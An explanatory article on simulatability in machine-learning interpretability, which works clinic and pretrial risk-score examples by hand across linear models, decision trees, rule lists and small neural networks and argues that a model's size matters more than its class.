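# Simulatability: whether a person can step through a model, and why its size matters more than its class

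## What does it mean for a person to step through a model?

A predictive model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and carry out, in reasonable time, every calculation that leads to the prediction. The idea is part of research on interpretability, which studies how far people can understand what machine learning models compute. Simulatability is one of the usual grounds for calling linear models and decision trees interpretable and neural networks opaque. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the standard definition, but it also notes that no class of model is simulatable because of its class alone, which complicates the usual division between interpretable and opaque classes.

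### Models, features and parameters

A model here is a fixed function that takes an input and returns a prediction. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, write it as f<sub>θ</sub>(x), where x is the input and θ stands for the parameters. The input consists of features, such as a person's age or the brightness of a pixel. The parameters are the numbers and choices that training fixes and that the model then uses for every prediction, such as the weight on a feature or the threshold at which a tree branches. Gambhir and colleagues take it as an axiom that machine-learned models differ from older scientific models, including Newton's laws, only in size. The comparison is useful even without fully accepting that axiom, because people worked out planetary positions by hand for centuries, and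 nothing in the definition of a function requires a computer.

Simulatability concerns only prediction, which is separate from training. For example, some American courts consult a score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) when deciding whether to release a person before trial. *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*, from the UNM Institute for Social Research, reports that Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, built the score from roughly 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions. According to a Stanford Law School fact sheet (2019), the developers took the weights from a logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and then simplified them for easier scoring. This training happened once, and nobody expects a lawyer to repeat it. To make a prediction for a new defendant, someone looks up nine facts, reads the points for each from a table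 and adds them.

Five model classes, or families of models, come up again and again in the literature.

- A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Logistic regression is a variant that turns the total into a probability.
- A decision tree is a branching series of tests on the features, in which each result determines the next test until a branch ends in a prediction.
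- A rule list is a sequence of if–then rules, and the first rule that fits the input gives the prediction.
- A neural network consists of layers of small units, each of which takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before and applies a simple function to it, such as replacing negative totals with zero.
- The k-nearest neighbours method keeps the training examples and predicts the majority label among the k examples closest to the input.

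### Two demands in one definition

Lipton's definition contains two different requirements. Lipton writes that a model is transparent in the strictest sense if a person can "contemplate the entire model at once". Lipton spells this out by adding that a person who fully understands a model should be able to take the input and the parameters and "in *reasonable* time step through every calculation required to produce a prediction". The two requirements are easy to confuse because they amount to the same thing for a very small model. For example, anyone who can hold a three-question decision tree in mind can also step through it.

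A person may be able to work through all of a model's calculations without being able to hold the whole model in mind at once. To run a linear model with 500 features, for example, a person multiplies 500 pairs of numbers and keeps a running total. At fifteen seconds for each product and addition, this takes about two hours with a calculator, which is tedious but feasible, and the result is the model's own prediction if the person makes no mistakes. But at each step, the person has only one weight, one feature value and a subtotal in view.

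A worksheet further widens the gap between carrying out a model's calculations and understanding the model. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) wanted members of the public to run models without any training in how they work. They wrote out each calculation as lines with blank boxes and instructions to multiply across, add down, or copy the larger of a number and zero. The neural network took one page per layer. Someone can fill in every box correctly without knowing that the boxes make up a neural network.

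A model's rule can be easy to hold in mind even when applying it by hand would take too long. Gambhir and colleagues count numerical simulations as models, including simulations of the universe built on Newtonian gravity. The law of gravity fits on one line, and a physics student can easily hold it in mind, but applying it by hand to millions of bodies over millions of time steps would take longer than a lifetime. Whether the student is contemplating "the entire model" depends on whether the bodies' starting positions are part of the model, which Lipton's wording doesn't settle.

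Only the second demand is easy to check, by giving a person an input and seeing whether they get the right number. There is no comparable test of whether they can contemplate the whole model. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) therefore treats simulatability as a measurable proxy for that ability, and measures it by whether people can reproduce the output within a reasonable time and margin of error. The 500-feature example suggests that the proxy is loose, because a person can work through some models that are far too big to think about all at once. Still, working through the model is what matters for many purposes, and the definition at the start of this section is based on it.

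Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that human capacities are limited enough to confine the disagreement to several orders of magnitude. That is still a wide range, since three orders of magnitude separate a minute from most of a day. In practice, the task narrows it. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, point out that a decision at a patient's bedside leaves very little time to take in an explanation, while a scientist or someone looking for discrimination may be willing to spend hours. Whether a model is simulatable therefore depends on who is using it and how much time they have, so the two-hour linear model is simulatable for an auditor but takes too long to be useful to a nurse.

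### Meaningful parts and understood training

Lipton lists simulatability as one of three kinds of transparency. The other two often travel with it, which is why people confuse them.

A model is decomposable if each of its inputs, parameters and calculations has an intuitive explanation. Lipton's example is a node in a decision tree that corresponds to the plain description "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". A model can be simulatable without being decomposable. Suppose a bank replaces the names of its features with codes, so that a tree branches on whether V17 exceeds 0.4. A person can step through this tree as fast as the medical one, because the comparisons work the same way, but cannot tell what V17 means.

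Lipton is wary of decomposability even where the features have clear names. The weights of a linear model depend on what other features it includes, even though they look like strengths of association. For example, a weight linking vaccination to the risk of flu may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy or weakened immunity, presumably because the people most at risk are also the most likely to get vaccinated. Someone running the model by hand can ignore this, because they can do the multiplication with either sign.

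Algorithmic transparency is about the training procedure. For a linear model, Lipton notes, one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on data that nobody has yet seen. In 2016 Lipton could point to no such guarantee for deep neural networks, whose training methods worked well for reasons that researchers did not understand. The property has no bearing on how hard the finished model is to run. A network with three hidden units takes the same few dozen operations whether or not anyone can prove how its weights came about, and a linear model with a million weights remains hopeless for a person despite the proof. (Human beings, Lipton adds, have none of the three kinds of transparency.)

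### Running a model and predicting what it will do

The word "simulatability" is also confusing because researchers use it in two ways. Slack and colleagues follow Lipton and call a model simulatable when a person can run it without a computer and get the correct output. Other researchers require only that a person can predict the output, by whatever means.

The second use goes back to two experimental tasks that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and must say what change to the input would produce a different one. Doshi-Velez and Kim allowed the explanation to be the model itself, in which case forward simulation may just mean running the model by hand. The two uses are close in that case, but they diverge when the explanation is something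 else, such as a list of influential words or a similar past case.

A person can predict a model's outputs without stepping through its calculation, as a study by Hase and Bansal (2020), *Evaluating Explainable AI*, shows. They define a simulatable model as one whose behaviour a person can predict on new inputs. Their participants were undergraduates with some computer science or statistics. The models were neural networks, one judging whether a film review was positive and the other whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted again. They never carried out the network's calculation. Even before seeing any explanations, they were right about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on incomes. They could not have reached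 these scores just by giving the true answers, because Hase and Bansal had balanced the cases between the model's successes and its mistakes. The students had learned something about the models' behaviour from the examples, or shared some of their errors.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) describes simulatability as a way of evaluating explanations, and uses large language models in place of people to predict a target model's output. In the barest condition, the language model received a description of the task and the names of the possible classes, but no explanation or examples of the target model's behaviour. It still matched the target model's output more than 70% of the time on several datasets. The target model got half of the test items wrong, so a simulator that always gave the true answer would have scored 50%. To reach 70%, the simulator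 had to make the same mistake as the target on at least two in five of the items the target got wrong. A simulator can evidently do well at this kind of task without knowing anything specific about the model.

A person can also step through a model without being able to predict its output. Someone halfway through the linear model's 500 multiplications will get the right answer but may have no idea what it will be.

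Current research often uses "simulatability" to mean predicting a model's output. The main measure in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) is the share of 20 test cases in which a participant correctly predicts an AI's decision from an explanation, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) defines simulatability similarly. This is a sensible way to test whether explanations help, but it gives little evidence of whether a person could do the model's work. Below, "simulatability" means carrying out the model's own calculation, and the other skill is called "predicting the output".

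### Checking a client's risk score

Most people who use a model have no reason to run it themselves, because computers are faster and make fewer mistakes. The clearest exception is someone who has to challenge a particular result. Slack and colleagues give the example of a defence lawyer whose client has received a score from a machine-learned risk assessment. The lawyer may want to verify that the score is correct, or to ask a what-if question about how the prediction would change if the input were different.

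With the PSA, a lawyer can do both by hand. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) gives the full point tables, and NACDL, the American association of criminal defence lawyers, provides them to its members in *PSA Scoring Grids*. Suppose that the client has a pending charge, one earlier misdemeanour conviction and one missed court date in the past year, with no violence and no time served. The jail's records give the client's age as 21, but the statewide criminal history gives a date of birth that would make the client 31, and shows adult arrests going back ten years. Arizona Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) works through this same conflict and advises that such a record is compelling evidence for the older age. The table for the risk of a new arrest then gives the following.

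| Factor | Points if 21 | Points if 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Age at current arrest (22 or younger: 2) | 2 | 0 |
| Pending charge | 3 | 3 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | 0 | 0 |
| Prior violent conviction | 0 | 0 |
| Missed court date in past two years (just one: 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 5 |
| Score on the scale from 1 to 6 | 5 | 4 |

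The wrong birth date raises the client's final score by a whole point. The lawyer can also see that it doesn't change the separate score for failing to appear in court, because age is not in that table. A pending charge (1), a prior conviction (1) and one recent missed court date (2) make 4 points, which convert to a score of 4 at either age. The lawyer can learn in a couple of minutes which error is worth raising before the judge.

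Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022), by contrast, strictly prohibits official assessors from calculating scores by hand, to avoid human error. It also requires every report to show the person's result on each of the nine factors, which gives the lawyer the inputs needed to check the software's score. Since software seldom adds wrongly, a check by hand will mostly find a wrong input, such as the birth date, and show how much it matters.

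To step through a defendant's risk score, a lawyer needs access to the calculation as well as the ability to do the arithmetic. EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019) reports that Idaho was the first American state to pass a law specifically on transparency in these tools. The statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *Pretrial risk assessment tools*, entitles a party to review "all calculations and data" behind the defendant's own score. It also stops builders from using trade secrecy to block disclosure of the records behind the tool. The Idaho Supreme Court's order *In Re* (2024) approved two tools that courts may consider from January 2025, one of which is the PSA.

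Elsewhere, a defendant may have much less information. In *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin case, the defendant objected to a sentence based partly on COMPAS, a commercial risk score whose method the vendor kept secret. The objection failed. According to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the state's supreme court stressed that the score drew partly on a criminal history that could be verified, so the defendant could challenge the score on that basis. A lawyer could therefore find a wrong birth date, but couldn't work out whether correcting it would change the score without seeing the calculation.

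## How are linear models, decision trees, rule lists and small neural networks run by hand?

The lawyer's table of points is close to a linear model with the multiplications already done. Other classes need different procedures, which are easiest to compare when every model has the same job. Suppose a clinic phones patients who seem likely to miss their appointments. It uses two features, how many days ahead the patient booked and how many appointments the patient missed in the past year. Today's patient booked 20 days ahead and has missed two appointments. The models' weights are round numbers to keep the arithmetic short.

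The step count after each run is the number of multiplications, additions and comparisons needed for one prediction. A subtraction counts as an addition.

### A linear model

The clinic's linear model has a weight of 0.1 for each day and 1.5 for each missed appointment. It also has an intercept of −4, a fixed number added to every total. The clinic phones the patient if the total is above zero.

1. Multiply the days by their weight: 20 × 0.1 = 2.
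2. Multiply the missed appointments by their weight: 2 × 1.5 = 3.
3. Add the products: 2 + 3 = 5.
4. Add the intercept: 5 − 4 = 1.
5. Compare the total with zero: 1 is above zero, so the clinic phones.

That is five steps. With d features, the model takes 2d + 1 steps: d multiplications, d additions (including the one for the intercept) and one comparison. The count is the same for every patient, even when the case is obvious.

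The intermediate numbers are easy to interpret. The wait contributed 2 to the total and the missed appointments contributed 3. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, lists several properties that make linear models easy to understand, and three of them apply here. Each weight belongs to one feature, the contributions are added together, and a given change in a feature always changes the total by the same amount. For example, one more missed appointment adds 1.5 whether the patient booked two days or two months ahead.

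Each step is easy, but a long sum gives a person many chances to make a mistake. If someone gets each step right 99% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, they will work through a model with nine features without a mistake about 83% of the time. They would almost never work through the two-hour model with 500 features without one. Some mistakes do no harm, because the clinic only needs to know whether the total is above or below zero. An error of 0.5 wouldn't change the answer for this patient, but it could for someone whose true total was 0.1.

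Nurses do sums like this every day to see whether patients may be getting worse. An early warning score gives points to each vital sign, such as pulse and breathing rate, and the nurse adds them up. *‘Errors’ and omissions in paper-based early warning scores* cites a study by Smith and Oakey that found errors in more than 20% of totals, although the hospital was introducing the score during an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, a review, reports a study in which staff miscalculated NEWS, a British early warning score, for 18.9% of patients.

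Other research cited in *‘Errors’ and omissions in paper-based early warning scores* found that people also make many errors in assigning the points, before they add them. In one simulation the review describes, only 11% of trained nurses calculated a related score correctly. But only 53% of them measured the patient's breathing rate, which the score requires, so bad arithmetic can't explain most of the failures.

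Weights from training are rarely as round as the clinic's. On one worksheet that Slack and colleagues gave their participants, the weights were 0.2, −0.09, −0.26, 0 and −0.21, with an intercept of 0.02. One step was to multiply −220 by −0.09. The answer is 19.8, but it is easy to lose the sign or misplace the decimal point. Multiplying all the weights and the intercept by 100 turns them into whole numbers, with weights of 20, −9, −26, 0 and −21 and an intercept of 2. The yes-or-no answers stay the same, because multiplying everything by the same positive number doesn't change whether a total is above or below zero. The clinic can multiply by ten and use 1 point per day, 15 per missed appointment and an intercept of −40. Today's patient then gets a total of 10 instead of 1.

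Rounding is harder to notice. A weight printed as −0.09 may stand for anything between −0.095 and −0.085, and with an input of −220 the rounding can shift the product by up to 1.1. Someone working from rounded weights is running a slightly different model. If the total is close to zero, their answer may differ from the computer's even if they make no mistakes.

Logistic regression adds a step that few people can do in their heads. It turns the total, z, into a probability using the formula 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), where e is about 2.718. Today's patient, with a total of 1, gets a probability of 0.73. Slack and colleagues had participants do this calculation with 2.7 in place of e, and suggested typing the formula into Google's search bar. Participants then had to answer yes if the result was at least 0.5.

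They could have skipped the exponential, which is needed only to get the probability itself. The formula gives exactly 0.5 when the total, z, is zero, and the result rises as z rises, so with a cut-off of 0.5 the answer is yes unless z is negative. Other cut-offs take little more work. If the clinic wanted to phone everyone with more than a 20% chance of missing their appointment, someone could work out once that this corresponds to a total of −1.39, and everyone else could compare their totals with that number.

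### A decision tree

The clinic's decision tree contains three questions, but each patient faces only two of them.

- Has the patient missed at least one appointment in the past year?
  - If yes, did the patient book more than 14 days ahead? Phone if yes, and don't phone if no.
  - If no, did the patient book more than 30 days ahead? Phone if yes, and don't phone if no.

Today's patient has missed two appointments, so the next question is whether they booked more than 14 days ahead. They did, so the clinic phones. This took two comparisons and no arithmetic. A tree takes one comparison for each level on the path from the first question to the prediction, however many features there are. If the clinic held 500 facts about each patient, a tree with two levels would still take two comparisons. Räz similarly points out that a person may be able to grasp a small tree even when there are many features,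 because they can ignore the ones the tree doesn't use.

Counting comparisons leaves out some of the work. Slack and colleagues counted operations by tracing a program as it ran. At each question, the program looked up the feature's value, checked whether the path had ended, and chose a branch. A path with five levels took 17 operations and a path with ten levels took 32, or roughly three per level. This count may be closer to the real effort, because a person also has to find the right number on the patient's form and the right box on the diagram. Both counts grow in proportion to the length of the path.

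People usually argue that trees are interpretable because a path can be read as a sentence. For example, the clinic phones today's patient because they have missed at least one appointment and booked more than 14 days ahead. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) explains that anyone can rewrite a whole tree as a set of if–then rules in this way, and that each case ends at exactly one leaf (the end of a branch). The form may also be familiar. Räz quotes a standard statistics textbook's suggestion that trees are popular among medical scientists perhaps because they mimic the way a doctor thinks.

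However, the sentence may include unnecessary conditions. For a patient who has missed no appointments and booked 40 days ahead, the path gives "phone, because the patient has missed no appointments and booked more than 30 days ahead". But the clinic would also phone a patient who booked 40 days ahead and *had* missed appointments, because the threshold for those patients is 14 days. The first condition is true but irrelevant, and it sounds as though a clean record counted against the patient. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) reports that the number of unnecessary features on a path can be arbitrarily large. Following the path still gives the right prediction, but the unnecessary features weaken the claim that the path is a good explanation.

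The typical mistake with a tree is taking the wrong branch. If someone misreads the record of today's patient and answers no to the first question, they will then ask whether 20 is more than 30 and decide not to phone. The later questions on the wrong branch may have nothing to do with the patient's case. In a linear model, a small slip usually makes the total only slightly wrong, and it may still be on the right side of zero. Values at the threshold are easy to get wrong, because "more than 14 days" and "14 days or more" look alike but give different answers for a patient who booked exactly 14 days ahead.

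### A rule list

*Learning Decision Lists* (Rivest, 1987) introduced rule lists, under the name "decision lists", as an extended "if–then–else if" rule. The first rule that fits a case gives the prediction, and the last rule fits every case, so there is always a prediction. The clinic's rule list follows.

1. If the patient has missed at least one appointment and booked more than 14 days ahead, phone.
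2. Otherwise, if the patient booked more than 30 days ahead, phone.
3. Otherwise, don't phone.

Both conditions of the first rule hold for today's patient, so the run ends after two comparisons. A patient who has missed one appointment and booked ten days ahead meets the first condition, fails the second and third, and ends up at the last rule after three comparisons. That is the maximum for this list, because a run takes at most one comparison per condition.

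This list gives the same prediction as the tree for every possible patient. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, point out that every rule list is a decision tree and every decision tree has an equivalent rule list. But the two can take different amounts of work to run. For the patient who has missed one appointment and booked ten days ahead, someone following the list literally has to check whether the patient booked more than 30 days ahead, while someone using the tree doesn't. Rivest describes a trade-off between structure and tests, in which a list has a simpler shape than a tree but each of its rules can combine several conditions.

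A rule list can contain more conditions than anyone has to check in a single run. Angelino and colleagues trained a list to predict whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend within two years. It predicts yes for men aged 18 to 20, then for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, then for anyone with more than three prior offences, and no for everyone else. This makes five conditions if each age range counts as one. But nobody is in both age ranges, so at least one of the first two rules fails on age alone. Checking the rules in order therefore takes at most four comparisons, and only three for a 30-year-old.

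Rule lists are considered interpretable largely because people take in if–then statements quickly. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites psychological evidence that they do, provided there are relatively few conditions. But each rule also depends on the ones before it, which makes a list harder to follow. *Interpretable machine learning for identifying ICU readmission risk in subgroups* (Yang, van der Meijden and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a list for classifying animals. The first rule is that an animal with feathers is a bird, and the second is that otherwise an animal with two legs is a chimpanzee. The second rule makes sense only because the first has already removed the birds. Someone who read it alone would classify a pigeon as a chimpanzee. To understand the twentieth rule in a long list, a reader has to keep the previous nineteen in mind.

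This mistake is harmless in the Florida list because its three rules with conditions all give the same answer. Someone can check them in any order, as long as they leave the final "no" until the end. The same is true of the clinic's list. Order matters when rules with different predictions can apply to the same case.

Yang and colleagues tried to remove the order of the rules. They trained a set of five rules to predict which intensive care patients at a Dutch hospital would have to return within a week of leaving. Each rule makes sense alone and has its own risk, such as 22.3% for patients with high urea and fast breathing. When two rules fit the same patient, the prediction is the share of readmissions among all past patients who fit either rule. This number isn't in the printed table of rules, and a person can't work it out from the two separate risks without knowing how many patients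 fit both. Yang and colleagues say that the risks of overlapping rules are so similar in practice that one could pick either. Doing so is good enough for many purposes, but it only approximates the model's prediction.

### A neural network with three hidden units

The clinic's neural network has three hidden units between the features and the prediction. Each unit has its own weights and intercept and replaces a negative total with zero.

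| Hidden unit | Total for today's patient | Value passed on |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 × 20 + 0.5 × 2 − 2 = 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.2 × 20 − 1.5 × 2 − 2 = −1 | 0 |
| C | −0.1 × 20 + 2 × 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 |

The final stage is a linear model whose features are the hidden units' values. The weights are 2, 0.4 and 0.5 and the intercept is −2, so the total is 2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 − 2 = 1.5. This is above zero, so the clinic phones.

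Each hidden unit takes two multiplications, two additions and one comparison with zero, so the three units take 15 steps. The final stage takes three multiplications, three additions and one comparison, which brings the total to 22 steps. With d features and h hidden units, the number of steps is h(2d + 1) + 2h + 1.

None of the 22 steps is harder than a step in the linear model, but the intermediate numbers are harder to interpret. In the linear model, the 3 was the contribution of the missed appointments, whereas unit C's output in the network, also 3, rises with missed appointments and falls with the length of the wait. Someone might call this output "unreliable even at short notice", but that would be a guess, because training doesn't require a hidden unit to stand for anything that has a name. Slack and colleagues labelled such numbers with letters in their worksheets.

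The weights are also harder to read, because the number of days has three of them, one negative, and its effect on the total depends on which units are above zero. For a patient with two missed appointments, unit A is above zero only if they booked more than 10 days ahead, unit B only if more than 25, and unit C only if fewer than 50. One extra day can therefore have four different effects, depending on how far ahead the patient booked.

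| Days booked ahead | Units above zero | Effect of one more day on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | C | −0.05 |
| 10 to 25 | A and C | +0.15 |
| 25 to 50 | A, B and C | +0.23 |
| Over 50 | A and B | +0.28 |

Anyone can work this out for three units and two features, but it takes much more effort than running the network once. In the linear model, the same information is a single number, 0.1, printed on the worksheet.

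A person running a network by hand is also unlikely to notice an arithmetic mistake. If someone working through the linear model found that two missed appointments contributed 30 points, they would probably suspect a misplaced decimal point. In the network, nobody knows what value unit C should have, so 30 looks no stranger than 3. The mistake then carries into the next stage, where another weight multiplies it.

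However, replacing negative numbers with zero can cancel a mistake. Someone who calculated unit B as −5 instead of −1 would still pass on zero. One worksheet from Slack and colleagues is an extreme case. Its network has two features and two successive layers of three hidden units, which take 15 and 21 steps by the same method of counting. The first two units in the first layer come to 206.54 and 16.42, but all three units in the second layer are negative and become zero. The final total is therefore −4.78, the intercept of the last stage, and the answer is no. Someone could have calculated the first unit as 200 instead of 206.54 and still reached the same total.

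### Why linear models and trees count as interpretable

*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* lists decision trees, rules and linear models as the few models the field recognises as interpretable. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) reserve the term "fully interpretable" for models whose full calculations people can understand, and give sparse trees and sparse linear models as examples. A sparse model leaves out most of the possible weights or splits.

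Anyone who can multiply, add and compare can run a linear model or the clinic's network, and a tree requires only comparing. The simplicity of the operations therefore doesn't separate the classes. The better reasons for treating the classes differently are that each weight in a linear model belongs to one feature and that a path through a tree can be read as a sentence. Both help a person make sense of the steps, but a person can get the right answer without either.

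Räz argues that people understand a linear model through the form of its equation, and a tree through the way it divides up the possible inputs. A person who knows how a linear model behaves around one patient knows how it behaves around every patient, whereas one branch of a tree gives no information about the others. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) separates the two classes in a similar way, using Lipton's categories. It lists small trees under simulatability and linear models under decomposability, because each feature in a linear model has its own weight. These labels describe each class's main strength, and the clinic's linear model is plainly simulatable too.

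Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, propose a single number for comparing the classes directly. They call it "decision complexity", the minimum number of parameters a model needs to make a prediction on a new case. In practice, they count the features plus the intercept for a linear model, all the questions and leaves for a tree, and all the connections for a neural network. They give no rule for rule lists.

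| Model | Step count in general | Steps for today's patient | Decision complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 2d + 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Decision tree | One per level on the path | 2 | 7 |
| Rule list | At most the number of conditions | 2 | – |
| Neural network | h(2d + 1) + 2h + 1 | 22 | 9 |

The tree ties with the rule list for the fewest steps, but its decision complexity is more than twice the linear model's. This is because Jo and colleagues count the whole tree, including the question about 30 days, which isn't used for today's patient. Their count fits poorly with their own definition, since the prediction needed only two thresholds and one leaf's label. It better measures how much someone would have to read to know the whole tree.

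*Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) suggests a limit for a person of normal cognition: a linear regression with at most two variables, or a tree with two levels and four leaves. The clinic's linear model and tree are exactly at this limit. The lawyer's table for the risk of a new arrest has seven factors, so it would fail, even though adding up the points takes a minute or two. The limit makes more sense for Lipton's other demand, that a person should be able to hold the entire model in mind at once.

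## Why does the size of a model usually matter more than its class?

The clinic's neural network takes 22 steps, and a linear model with 11 features takes 23. Someone who chose the linear model because linear models are supposed to be interpretable would have slightly more arithmetic to do. The comparison favors the network, which has only two features. With 11 features and the same three hidden units, it would take 76 steps. But a person running a finished model has to carry out every step in it, and they can't work out the number of steps from its class alone.

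### Lipton's argument from human limits

Lipton argues that human limits keep disagreements about a "reasonable" time to step through a model within several orders of magnitude. Models in every class vary in size by far more than that. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not interpretable in themselves. A linear model with enough features, an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

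Suppose, as a rough estimate, that each step takes ten seconds, including finding the right number and writing down the result. A nurse who can spare one minute can carry out six steps, and an auditor who sets aside a 40-hour week can carry out 14,400. Their ideas of a reasonable time differ by a factor of 2,400, yet a linear model with 7,200 features is too long for both of them. Linear models can easily exceed this size. One for photographs of 100 by 100 pixels, with a feature for each pixel's brightness, has 10,000 features. KDnuggets' *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015), an earlier version of the argument, gives the example of a linear model with a million features, which would take a person 231 days without sleep to run once.

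No class of model guarantees simulatability, but class is often a useful guide in practice. The point scores that courts and hospitals use tend to have around ten features, while people mostly use neural networks for jobs like recognising images or writing text, where the networks have millions of parameters or more. Someone who guesses that an unfamiliar neural network is too big to run by hand will usually be right. But this is a guess about size, and anyone who has the model can count the steps instead.

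### Three ways to measure size

Lipton also noticed that the number of nodes in a tree can grow much faster than the length of the path from the first question to a leaf. Simulatability may therefore have two subtypes, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the computation needed for a prediction. For example, a tree with twenty full levels of questions, each with twice as many as the one above, contains 1,048,575 questions, but a person running it answers only twenty of them.

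The total size is the model's stored size, which is everything someone must write down to specify it, whether weights, nodes or stored examples. The computation is the step count.

Whether stored size or path length matters more depends on what a person wants to know. Suppose a court used the tree with a million questions to decide whom to release before trial. A defence lawyer could check a client's result in a few minutes, because the path to it is short. But nobody could read the whole tree to find out whether some branch treats defendants differently because of their postcode, so someone auditing it for discrimination would need a much smaller tree.

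A linear model can also store many weights but take few steps to run. A spam filter may have a weight for each of 50,000 words, with a feature that is 1 if the word appears in the email and 0 if it doesn't. For an email with 100 different words, 49,900 of the products of weight and feature are zero, so a person can skip them. They look up the other 100 weights, add them to the intercept and compare the total with zero, which takes 101 steps instead of 100,001. The number of steps depends on how many different words the email contains, while the model stays the same size.

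A third measure is rule length, the length of the instructions for using the model, excluding the parameters and stored data they refer to. The instructions for a linear model fit in one sentence, whether it has two features or a million. Rule length therefore affects how long it takes to teach someone the procedure, but it is a poor guide to whether they will ever finish it. The simulation of the universe built on Newtonian gravity, for example, has short rules that a person could never finish applying.

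### How much of a model a person can hold in mind

Lipton's other requirement, that a person should be able to contemplate the whole model at once, limits its size much more tightly. In *The Magical Number Seven* (1956), Miller discussed experiments in which people repeated back a list they had heard, and put the span of immediate memory at about seven items. Interpretability researchers often cite this number as a reason to prefer sparse models.

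Later estimates are mostly lower. *The Magical Mystery Four*, by the psychologist Nelson Cowan, describes a central memory store that holds three to five meaningful items in young adults. The number is still disputed, and Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, list other studies with estimates between five and eight. They ran experiments comparing two tasks that had led to different estimates. In one, people pressed a key for each feature they noticed in a figure, such as its colour or shape. In the other, they judged whether a coloured square had changed after a brief glimpse. The estimated capacity was one unit higher in the first task. Morra and colleagues concluded that both tasks draw on the same capacity, but that people judging the squares use one unit of it for the procedure. If this is right, someone running a model from memory may also need some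 of their capacity to remember what to do, which leaves less for the numbers.

None of these estimates translates directly into a maximum number of parameters, because the limit applies to what Miller called chunks, which are groups of things that a person has learned to treat as one unit. Miller describes a colleague, Sidney Smith, who practised regrouping strings of zeros and ones into larger numbers until he could repeat about 40 digits without error, when most people manage about nine. A linear model with 21 weights that all equal 1 is easy to remember in the same way, because a person only has to remember to count. The four worksheet weights of 0.2, −0.09, −0.26 and −0.21 are harder to keep in mind because they follow no pattern.

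How the parts of a model depend on one another also matters. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Graeme Halford and colleagues asked people to interpret graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on the others. In a three-way interaction, for example, long waits might make patients more likely to miss appointments, but mainly if they are young, and only on weekdays. People can't easily split such a problem into smaller ones, because they have to consider all the variables together. According to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), 30 academics used bar graphs to complete descriptions of the interactions. They were slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and no better than chance with five-way ones.

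This result helps explain why a linear model can seem easier to grasp than its number of parameters suggests. It has no interactions unless someone builds them into the features, so a person can think about each weight separately. In a tree with five levels, the effect of the last answer may depend on all four answers before it. A person can still follow the path easily because they answer one question at a time. With pen and paper, they also don't have to remember earlier results, so time limits them long before working memory does.

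### The majority of 21 answers

A model's size depends partly on its class, because the same predictions can require a small model in one class and an enormous one in another. Suppose a clinic asks 21 yes-or-no questions about each patient and phones the patient if at least 11 answers are yes.

As a linear model, this takes 22 numbers: 21 weights, all equal to 1, and an intercept of −10.5. Each yes counts as 1 and each no as 0, so the total is above zero exactly when there are 11 or more yes answers. Working through it takes 43 steps, or 22 without the multiplications by 1.

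With a decision tree, a person can go through the questions in order and stop as soon as either answer has come up 11 times. This takes 11 to 21 comparisons, fewer than the linear model's 43 steps. But the tree has 705,432 leaves and would fill more than 14,000 pages at 50 leaves to a page.

No smaller tree can give the right answer for every patient. The proof is based on the 352,716 ways a patient can have exactly 11 yes answers out of 21.

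1. The path for such a patient must ask about all 11 of the yes answers. If it skipped one, then another patient with a no for that question and the same answers to the others would reach the same leaf. That patient has only ten yes answers and should get the opposite prediction.
2. Two different patients of this kind can't share a leaf. The path to the leaf has already found 11 yes answers, and each patient has only 11, so their yes answers would have to be the same.
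3. The tree therefore needs at least 352,716 leaves that say to phone. The same argument for patients with exactly 11 no answers gives another 352,716 leaves that say not to phone, which makes 705,432.

The tree that asks the questions in order has exactly this many leaves. Each "phone" leaf comes just after the eleventh yes. If the remaining answers are all no, the patient is one of the 352,716 in the proof, and each of those patients matches one "phone" leaf. The "don't phone" leaves work in the same way.

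Adding features increases the difference. With 23 questions, the smallest tree has 2,704,156 leaves, nearly four times as many as before, while the linear model needs only two more numbers.

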